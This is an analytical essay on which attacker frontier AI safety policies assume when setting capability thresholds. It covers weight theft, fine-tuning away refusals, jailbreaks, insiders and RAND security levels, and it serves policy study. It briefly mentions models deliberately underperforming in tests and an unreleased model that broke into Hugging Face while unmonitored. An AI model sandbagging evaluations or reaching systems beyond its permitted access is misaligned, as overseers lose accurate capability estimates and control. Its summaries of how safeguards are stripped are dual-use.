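# Weight thieves and fine-tuning attackers as the reference actor for AI danger thresholds

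## Danger thresholds and the attackers they assume

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which an AI model could contribute to catastrophic harm unless further protections are in place. Companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in their safety policies, test new models against them, and commit to adding protections or halting once a model reaches one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, twelve companies had such a policy, and nine of them defined thresholds by what a model can do. Most policies cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover the automation of AI research.

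A threshold describes a model, but in most of these scenarios someone has to use the model to cause harm. The reference actor is the person or group whose access, skill and resources a company assumes when it sets a threshold. The company may assume a paying customer, who faces refusals and filters and whose account it can close, or someone who has stolen the model and removed those protections. Assuming a thief makes the same model look more dangerous and so lowers the threshold. Whether that is prudent or exaggerated depends on how likely such an attacker is and how much more the attacker could do than a customer could.

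### What there is to steal, and what protects it

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who can read the finished file can copy it, then run and alter the model without the developer. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet.

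Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data. It has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a general model to legal drafting or to a language with little written material. An attacker can use the same procedure to train a model to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning access comes either from a service the developer sells or from having the model's weights.

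Safeguards are the measures that stop a capable model from helping with harm. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, covers several types. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The most important difference between the safeguards here is where they operate. Some are built into the weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and data filtering removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Most of the others run on the developer's servers. Separate programs read requests and answers and block the bad ones, other programs monitor the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, staff review flagged conversations, and identity checks decide who gets an account.

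Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run it without the server-side measures. Measures built into the weights remain in the copy, but the holder can try to undo or bypass them. Refusal training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capability, and fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Filtering the training data limits what the model knows, but an attacker can supply the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

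### From a test result to a decision

To set a danger threshold, developers begin with a threat model, a detailed account of how some actor could use the AI system to cause a catastrophe, and ask which steps the system would have to supply. From this they derive what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls an enabling capability threshold, a level of ability that could permit extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards.

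Evaluators then test the model with question sets, staged tasks, attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Because a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, evaluators often use a helpful-only model, a version that almost never refuses. They also try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by improving prompts, connecting it to tools, allowing it more computation per question, or fine-tuning it on the skill being tested.

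If the results reach the enabling threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or continue training it. The developer bases this judgement on the test scores, the expected strength of the safeguards and the state of society's other defences.

Developers make assumptions about the attacker at several points in this procedure, and those assumptions need not match. A developer could write its threat model around an amateur, test the model with the resources of a professional team, and then judge its safeguards as though everyone used the model through the developer's own service. Each step might look reasonable on its own, but the final judgement would overlook someone who steals the weights, unless the developer assessed their security separately.

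A capability threshold differs from an estimate of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that other industries often set limits on risk directly. American aviation rules, for instance, cap the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set limits on capability instead, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes model capability as their usual stand-in for risk.

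The stand-in is imperfect because capability is only one ingredient. Koessler and colleagues name others, among them the number of malicious actors, their capacity and their willingness to use the model. A rough formula shows how the ingredients fit together:

R(c) = Σ nₐ · qₐ · pₐ(c) · h

Here c is the model's capability and the sum runs over kinds of actor. For each kind, n is the number of people or groups who would attempt the harm, q is the chance that any one of them gets the necessary access, and p(c) is the added chance of success that a model of capability c gives them. The last term, h, is the size of the harm. A risk threshold caps R, and a capability threshold caps c. A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by finding the highest c at which R stays under the cap.

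The choice of actor can change a risk estimate substantially, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a thousand ill-meaning customers each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with the model's help, for a total of 0.001 expected catastrophes. Suppose also that one criminal group has a 1% chance of stealing the weights and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds another 0.001. A developer that ignores the group misses half the risk, while one that treats the theft as certain puts the group's contribution at 0.1, a hundred times too high.

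In 2024, Koessler and colleagues raised a problem similar to this overestimate. They wrote that companies seemed to focus mainly on whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and much less on how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict where, for example, malicious actors have no access to the model. Even so, they recommended that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds when making decisions, and use risk thresholds to help set them, because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. Nobody has a long record of thefts and misuse from which to estimate q and p, as an aviation regulator has for rates of component failure. Leaving likelihood out partly reflects this lack of data, but it effectively sets q to one for whichever actor the developer imagines and to zero for everyone else.

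The word "added" in the definition of p refers to marginal risk, the risk a model brings beyond what other available models and tools already allow. If an equally able open-weight model is already available, stealing a closed one adds little risk. Measuring only marginal risk can miss what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which a series of models each add a small, acceptable amount of risk until the total is large.

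### Four properties of a reference actor

The word "attacker" is too coarse here because a reference actor has at least four properties that can vary separately: access to the model, technical skill, computing power and intent.

Bengio and colleagues rank models by how much access outsiders have. The lowest level is no access, followed by chat applications, programming interfaces, interfaces that also permit fine-tuning, and finally weights that anyone may download, with or without the training code and data. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) connects such levels to methods of attack. Anyone who can send a prompt can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. Retraining the model on human feedback requires at least an interface that allows fine-tuning. People with stolen weights are "effectively in the position of AI designers".

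*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists technical skill as one of six attributes a developer can use to profile adversaries before releasing an open-weight model. Its skill tiers, adapted from a standard language for sharing intelligence about cyberattacks, run from people who use existing tools without understanding them, through people who can set up their own workflows, to "pioneers" who extend what the field thought possible. Skill with AI is separate from skill in the harmful field, so an engineer who can fine-tune any model may be unable to grow a virus. In safety policies, "novice" and "expert" usually refer to skill with weapons. A threshold worded around a novice therefore leaves open whether that person is using the model through a chat window or has its weights.

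A thief has to find hardware to run a stolen model and to retrain it. This requirement is easy to overlook because customers use the developer's machines. A shortage of hardware matters more now that models do better on difficult problems when they can compute for longer before answering. A thief with a single machine might well get less out of a stolen model than a customer with a good jailbreak gets out of the original.

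*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks four kinds of actor on a single scale of skill and computing power. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and freely available fine-tuning software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and hardware comparable to an AI developer's. The scale is convenient and probably right on average, but it leaves out rich groups without engineers and gifted students without computing power.

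An attacker's intent determines what they use the other three for. Most people who download an open-weight model have no reason to remove its safeguards. Among those who mean harm, an extortionist, a terrorist cell and a state laboratory trying to catch up with a rival would use the same weights quite differently.

Which attacker is the worst case depends on the kind of harm. For example, a model might be able to guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen. If the graduate is an ordinary customer, refusals and filters make this harder, and the company may notice the attempt. If the weights are public, a graduate who lacks the skill to remove the refusals can look for a copy from which someone else has already removed them. A state weapons programme with its own virologists gains little from the model either way. If the model's dangerous capability is AI research instead, the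 graduate has too little computing power to do much with it, and a state laboratory with thousands of chips becomes the main concern.

### Six actors compared

The table applies these distinctions to the actors who come up most often. Here, "insider" means an employee or contractor with legitimate access to internal systems.

| Actor | Access | Safeguards that still apply | What the actor must supply alone |
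|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Prompts only | Refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, identity checks, limits on use | Materials, practical skill and whatever knowledge the model withholds |
| Customer who gets past refusals | Prompts only | Filters, monitoring, limits on use, closure of the account | A working jailbreak, and a new one after each repair |
| Fine-tuning customer | Prompts, plus training through the company's service | Where the company has them: screening of customers and training data, tests before and after training, filters and monitoring during use | Training examples that pass the screening, and the fee |
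| Insider | Internal versions, perhaps helpful-only; for some staff, the weights | Internal permissions, activity logs, the attention of colleagues | A way to avoid notice; hardware, if the insider takes the weights outside |
| Weight thief | A full private copy | Refusals and gaps in knowledge left by training, both open to alteration | The theft, hardware, engineers to get the model running, data for fine-tuning |
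| Downloader of an open-weight model | A full copy, often with instructions | Refusals and gaps in knowledge left by training, both open to alteration; licence terms | Hardware, and either fine-tuning skill or a copy that someone else has altered |

A customer who gets past a model's refusals still faces the developer's other safeguards, and the developer can watch and learn from what the customer does. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company with a closed model can fix it for all users at once, whereas nobody can recall open weights from everyone who has downloaded them. Fine-tuning customers fall between these two cases. They can change how the model behaves, but the altered model stays on the company's machines, and the company can withdraw it.

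Insiders fit the ladder of access worst. Developers need helpful-only versions for their own testing, and according to the Frontier Model Forum they may also give vetted outside researchers versions with reduced refusal training. People in these positions can get an unguarded model without stealing or fine-tuning one, so restraining them depends on their employer's internal controls.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights ends up with much the same thing as someone who downloads an open model's. But the developer of an open-weight model knows that strangers will alter it and can test for this before release, while the developer of a closed model may have relied on filters that a thief doesn't have to get past. Closed models are also more capable on average, although Bengio and colleagues put their lead over the best open-weight models at less than a year. The thief usually gets a better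 model but has more trouble getting started, since stolen weights come with no manual and no community of users.

### Capability, access and effort

Arguments about thresholds often fail to separate what a model can do, who can access it, and how hard the evaluator tried to draw out its abilities. This is understandable, since a single test score reflects all three. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the evaluator gave up early, or that refusals blocked the test. In the last case, the evaluator has measured a safeguard that some actors will not face.

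Effort is the hardest to judge from outside. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, because someone with better software around the model, more computing power or a different sense of its strengths may get more out of it. Models can also underperform on purpose during tests. The paper proposes that developers publish results as lower bounds, with the test conditions, and do the elicitation before release wherever they will have no control afterwards. The elicitation gain is the amount by which an actor exceeds the developer's own result. It may well be negative for many actors, because a company with its own engineers and data centres can probably get more out of its model than a small gang could.

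A common rule ties testing effort to the assumed attacker's capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, and gives fine-tuning as one example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on a similar standard. It gave one framework 75% for linking its testing effort to the resources of threat actors, and marked it down for not specifying those resources or how much computing power went into fine-tuning.

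The rule is sensible, but it gives a developer that takes an ordinary customer as its reference actor a reason to test less hard. If the weights later leak, the developer will have misjudged who can get at the model and will have a capability estimate that was never meant to cover a thief. But a developer can elicit capabilities thoroughly without taking a position on theft. Fine-tuning is a way to measure what a model can do, and it is worth doing even if no outsider will ever have fine-tuning access.

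### The useful range and its upper edge

A threshold set too low does more harm if dangerous capabilities are also useful. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, where systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of AI risk but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The most important use he has in mind is alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. If the world can manage only a limited slowdown, he suggests, there is a case for slowing down in this range, where the AI systems themselves can put the extra time to use.

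Carlsmith is far from sure that the range exists. Systems might become dangerous before they become useful enough, progress might carry developers through the range very quickly, or researchers might fail to elicit the useful work. Developers may also find it hard to tell when they are in the range.

His upper edge concerns what the AI could do of its own accord, and it depends on countermeasures. He writes that systems within the range "may only lack such options in virtue of our countermeasures". Some countermeasures, such as stronger cybersecurity across the world, protect against every copy of a model. Others, such as monitoring a model's actions and restricting what it can reach, work only on the machines where the developer has installed them, so they don't protect against a stolen copy running elsewhere. Human attackers lower the edge further, because a model too weak to overpower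 anyone by itself may be strong enough to help a determined group kill a great many people. The lower edge stays roughly where it was, since it depends on what the developer's own researchers can get from the model. Assuming a thief therefore narrows the range from above and could eliminate it.

In a comment on the essay, a reader named John objected that different actors have different danger lines, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Taken literally, this puts the upper edge at the most dangerous actor's line. But how much an actor's line matters depends on how likely that actor is to obtain the model and have the means to use it, and a threshold based on capability alone leaves out those likelihoods.

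The conflict between usefulness and danger is sharpest for models that can do AI research. Carlsmith expects systems capable enough to be useful for alignment research to also be capable of driving rapid progress in AI capabilities, if someone applies them to that task. Much of what makes such a model valuable to alignment researchers would also make it worth stealing for a thief with enough chips.

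## What safety frameworks and rules assume about the attacker

A company's safety policy can assume one attacker when testers measure what a model can do and another when managers decide whether the protections are good enough to go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that call for testing what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The policies differ more on the decision to go ahead, and parts of them make sense only if the weights stay on the company's own machines.

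### Testing with the refusals removed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the plainest wording on testing. Anthropic wrote that it should "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and would therefore test models without safety mechanisms that might hide a dangerous ability. Its testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from expert prompting, extra software around the model and fine-tuning. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

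This policy assumes an attacker with limited abilities. Anthropic asked whether a model could reach a threshold with "widely accessible" improvements, meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, it compared what people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed these people had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. They have the same access as someone who stole the model, though few of them could break into an AI company themselves. Any of them could use a copy that someone else had leaked.

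Anthropic also left some margin below the threshold because a customer might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or someone might steal it in the months after testing, and either could turn it into a model that crossed the threshold. In the same footnote, Anthropic conceded that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

Earlier versions of the policy told testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. The new standard is tied to an attacker, but it is harder to check than a fixed percentage, because outsiders need to know which adversary the company is trying to match and how hard its testers worked. Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, admits that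 some of its tests in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but these techniques are among the first a competent attacker would try.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar standard. Its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model, and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". OpenAI adjusts the testing to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. The framework therefore doesn't clearly require the same fine-tuning for a closed model, although someone who stole the weights could do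 it.

Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses shows only what an attacker gains by removing refusals. To find out whether fine-tuning could also supply a missing skill, evaluators have to try to teach the model the dangerous task. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted fine-tuning among a realistic attacker's resources whether or not the company meant to release the weights, so on paper its testers had to do this harder kind of testing.

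OpenAI allows for error by treating any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also reassesses a model when it lets customers fine-tune it or releases the weights, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Both are OpenAI's own decisions, so it can do the extra testing first, but a theft would come without warning.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, includes theft in its definition of misuse. It describes misuse as threat actors using the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltrated models are those copied out without permission) to cause harm. In testing, Google's evaluators seek to apply appropriate software, computing power and "other augmentations" so that they assess the systems people will probably build with the model. The framework's testing instructions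 don't commit them to removing refusals or fine-tuning the model, so it is unclear how closely the tests resemble an attack with stolen weights. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does, and therefore calls for conservative evaluations, except for the ability to do AI research.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Union's code of practice also ties elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers, so the elicitation required depends heavily on the scenarios a developer writes down. A scenario about stolen weights would require a fine-tuning team, while one about a customer with a jailbreak might require little more than skilled prompting.

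OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It repeats that a one-time elicitation result is a lower bound. It makes no specific commitment to test without refusals or with fine-tuning, so readers have to consult the voluntary Preparedness Framework to learn which attacker OpenAI's testers imitate. Anthropic also handles legal compliance separately and addresses SB 53's definitions in other documents.

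### Deciding whether the protections suffice

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company then asks whether anyone can get at the dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy set two standards for this. The deployment standard required Anthropic to stage attacks on its own product and show that people with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. The security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. A model that could significantly help amateurs make weapons had to meet both standards.

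Anthropic acknowledged that the deployment standard depended heavily on keeping control of the model. It wrote that a model might be unable to pass the staged attacks if the company released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning probably makes it easy to remove safeguards. Passing was therefore evidence only about how the safeguards held up against customers. The security standard addressed theft of the weights.

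Anthropic promised to delete the weights if it could not meet that standard and no interim measure gave the same assurance. It would also pause training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the security was in place. Under these promises, a dangerous model counted as a risk even if no customer ever used it, as one would expect from a company that took theft seriously. The standard did not cover theft by state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic or, from May 2025, by insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

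OpenAI's framework focuses on "the proposed deployment". Staff identify how that deployment could plausibly lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each possibility, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about malicious users: that they will be unable to get the capability out of the model, for example because its refusals withstand jailbreaks; that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm; or that the people with access are trustworthy. These claims provide little assurance about a stolen copy, since even refusals that withstand jailbreaks may not withstand retraining.

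OpenAI addresses theft through a separate set of security controls, which it requires for models that reach its "High" capability level. These include encryption, strong authentication, limits on staff access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI commits to preparing threat models for external and internal adversaries, but the framework doesn't name the groups these controls should stop. It is therefore unclear whether the company has accepted the risk of theft by a criminal gang, by a foreign intelligence service, or by neither. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards sections in general. It argues that they mostly lack any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

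The compliance document has the same weakness. OpenAI defines the risks it covers as including severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. Its examples start above 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Including storage matters because theft is one of the main ways a model sitting on a server could harm the public. But OpenAI chooses safety mitigations with the model's "release and distribution strategy" in mind, and describes its protections for weights without specifying an attacker.

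For its higher, "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. It promises to halt development until it has specified protections that would meet the standard. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

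By then OpenAI was revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had decided the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company has since introduced monitoring that checks every token, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The monitoring addresses what a model might do on OpenAI's own hardware, and a thief running a stolen copy elsewhere would have no reason to use it.

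When a model reaches one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company requires deployment safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before outsiders can use the model. It also requires the weights to have the security it recommends for that threshold. However, Google may judge a lower level adequate, for instance because similar models are no better protected, or conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

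Comparing a model's security with that of similar models makes some sense. If a thief could more easily steal an equally capable model from another company, extra security at Google would prevent little harm. However, the comparison doesn't show whether a determined group could steal Google's model. It could also become circular if each developer justified its own security by pointing to the others. Google seems aware of the wider problem, since it writes that its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

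Anthropic and Google have both given reasons for not guarding against every thief at the weapons thresholds. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its scenarios involved many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. Google reasons that the people who would gain the most help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat to its weights. Both arguments are reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but they are weaker if a capable thief publishes or sells it, because one theft could then supply many amateurs who could not have stolen it themselves. Google itself warns that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

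### How Anthropic's required attacker grows

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. For each threshold, version 3.4, effective July 8, describes the argument a developer should be able to make and the people that argument should cover. It no longer prescribes lists of controls for future models, which the company had found too rigid. For every threshold that concerns human misuse, the argument has to address both use of the product and theft of the weights.

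Anthropic sets these recommendations, which are meant for the whole industry, beside its own plans:

| Capability threshold | People the safety argument should cover | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Keep or improve its existing protections; it expects to meet the recommendation but gives no guarantee |
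| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, with tests for now limited to AI research | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the greatest possible access | Ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development, alignment tests, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review |

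The assumed attacker is stronger at higher thresholds because different people would benefit from each capability. Help with a known pathogen matters most to people who couldn't make one otherwise, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic pictures a team using it that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. Automated AI research would be valuable to almost any government, so Anthropic includes the strongest states among the attackers at that threshold.

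For known weapons, Anthropic mentions safeguards against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and outside applications. At the two higher thresholds, a developer should be able to argue that well-resourced groups would be unlikely to cause catastrophe through unauthorised access or through "stolen or modified model weights". Because this includes modified weights, the decision to accept risk has to account for a thief who fine-tunes the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest of the five levels of weight security defined by the research institute RAND. It gives that level for both thresholds, although the attackers differ.

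At the top threshold, the argument must also hold for malicious employees, including the chief executive. It must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for insiders who might alter the model without permission. Google is less strict about insiders at its misuse thresholds, where it judges ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions to be enough.

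Anthropic would base security requirements on the strongest plausible threat actor outside a credible industry safety regime. Companies in such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Whether a rival laboratory counts as a potential thief would then depend on what it had agreed to and whether anyone could enforce the agreement, as well as on its hacking skill.

These are Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, and it says it cannot unilaterally commit to following them. The last two columns of the table differ most where the attacker is strongest. For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plans include no promise to keep out well-resourced thieves. For automated research, it plans to look for ways to achieve unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it had started those projects by April 2026. The projects may not produce the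 security that the recommendation calls for, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold the model back until the results are in.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall protections if every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. Neither promise covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which may well be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would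 strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't commit to it.

The older policy was firmer, but it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, under which OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

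The 2026 policy weakens the obligation but in return gives outsiders more to examine. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the risk that remains after protections and discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommended standards. If a comparison with other developers is a major part of the decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company. Readers could therefore learn from a report that Anthropic was running a model without adequate protection against a strong thief, unless the company redacted that passage.

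Version 3.4 has no counterpart to the 2025 instruction to test models without safety mechanisms because someone might steal them. Anthropic instead promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, gives capability evaluations as an example, and says it can't specify future evaluations in much detail. Its testers may well work as they did before, but in the written policy the assumption of theft now appears in the argument for accepting a model rather than in the instructions for testing it.

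### Testing for a thief and planning for a customer

The three companies' policies allow a company to test a model as if someone had stolen it, then assume no theft when deciding whether to accept the risk. In the rough formula for risk used earlier, q is an actor's chance of getting access and p is the extra chance of success the model then provides. Testing a version without refusals helps to estimate p for someone with the weights. Attacking the finished product shows how much of that help a customer could get. To calculate the total risk, the company also needs q for each kind of thief, but none of the policies requires it to state one.

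The missing figure matters more as other safeguards improve, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, without any filters, customers would cause 0.01 expected catastrophes with a certain model, and thieves 0.001. The company then adds filters and monitoring that cut the customers' share a thousandfold, to 0.00001. Total risk falls from 0.011 to 0.00101. A company that assessed only its deployment would think the problem was nearly solved, though thieves now account for 99% of the remaining risk and further work on jailbreaks would barely reduce it.

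A company can consistently assume different attackers for the two steps, because testers are measuring the model while managers have to consider who will really have access to it. It is a problem, though, when a company relies on its security to rule out theft without saying which thieves that security can stop. Anthropic's 2025 standard named the groups it covered, so outsiders could at least dispute the list.

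Safety frameworks also allow for a model proving more capable after it is tested. In 2025 Anthropic forecast how far better elicitation might raise a model's scores before the next round of comprehensive testing. Google sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next assessment. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and revises its evaluations as needed. These measures suit a model the developer controls, because the developer can respond to a worrying result by strengthening the filters or withdrawing the model. If a thief has a copy, the developer can retest its own and learn that the stolen one has become more dangerous, but cannot change the stolen copy.

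A margin meant to cover theft would therefore have to last longer than the interval between tests, but only until anyone can download an equally capable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes up to about a year, so the developer would need to allow for that much improvement in the thief's methods.

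## Who could steal a model at each level of weight security

Without a stated chance of theft, the strength of a company's security is a rougher guide to which thieves matter. Anthropic and Google both refer to a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) when they recommend how well to protect weights. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to stop five increasingly capable classes of attacker.

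The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A skilled hacker group making opportunistic attacks on many companies at once falls into a lower class than the same group concentrating on one target. Similarly, an intelligence service moves from the fourth class to the fifth when a theft becomes one of its government's top priorities. RAND's highest class is roughly equivalent to an operation by a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

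| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for | Thieves who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products | Professional hackers and everyone more capable |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Insiders, determined criminal groups, states |
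| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them difficult, two independent layers of security | Intelligence services and leading state-backed hackers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by those services and hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |
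| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | The few such operations that still succeed |

Besides hacking, the 38 routes include bribing or blackmailing staff, planting a spy among job applicants, tampering with software the company depends on, and breaking in with weapons. RAND judged eight routes feasible only for the top two classes. Many others are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Because different routes can lead to the weights independently, strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. Excellent defences around a company's main servers don't protect a forgotten copy stored somewhere else.

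RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Customers need to reach a commercial model over the internet, and RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would need new equipment and probably help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years. The specialists disagreed more about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

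*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out the highest level's requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

### From a level to a list of thieves

The scale suggests that a company should count every thief above its security level as a reference actor and can set aside the rest. A company at SL2 has to consider what a crime syndicate could do with an unguarded copy of its model. At SL3, it can set aside the syndicate but still has to consider an intelligence service. The people it sets aside as thieves may still be dangerous as customers, and they could still get a copy from a stronger thief.

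The rule sorts thieves by ability and doesn't account for whether they will try. A company at SL3 has no reason to assume that every intelligence service has its model. It has to estimate how many would want the model enough to risk an operation, which depends on what the model can do and whether they could get something similar elsewhere.

A company also can't ignore the lower classes of attacker completely, because RAND defines most of its levels by what a system can "likely" stop. If a company's security defeats 99% of operations by crime syndicates, and syndicates make ten independent attempts while the model is still worth stealing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred attempts it is 63%. RAND likewise notes that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, so repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. A more valuable model attracts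 more attempts, so a company with the same defences may be able to disregard syndicates for one model but not for another.

The rule is hardest to apply to people who already have some connection to the company. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures overlap only partly. A company could therefore be well protected against a syndicate but not against its own engineers. It can rule out insiders as possible thieves only if it has the internal controls that SL3 calls for.

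The specialists RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about what to do. Some said a company could not secure its weights without limiting access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights, so an employee under pressure from a foreign intelligence service belongs in the same category of attacker as that service, however modest the employee's own skills.

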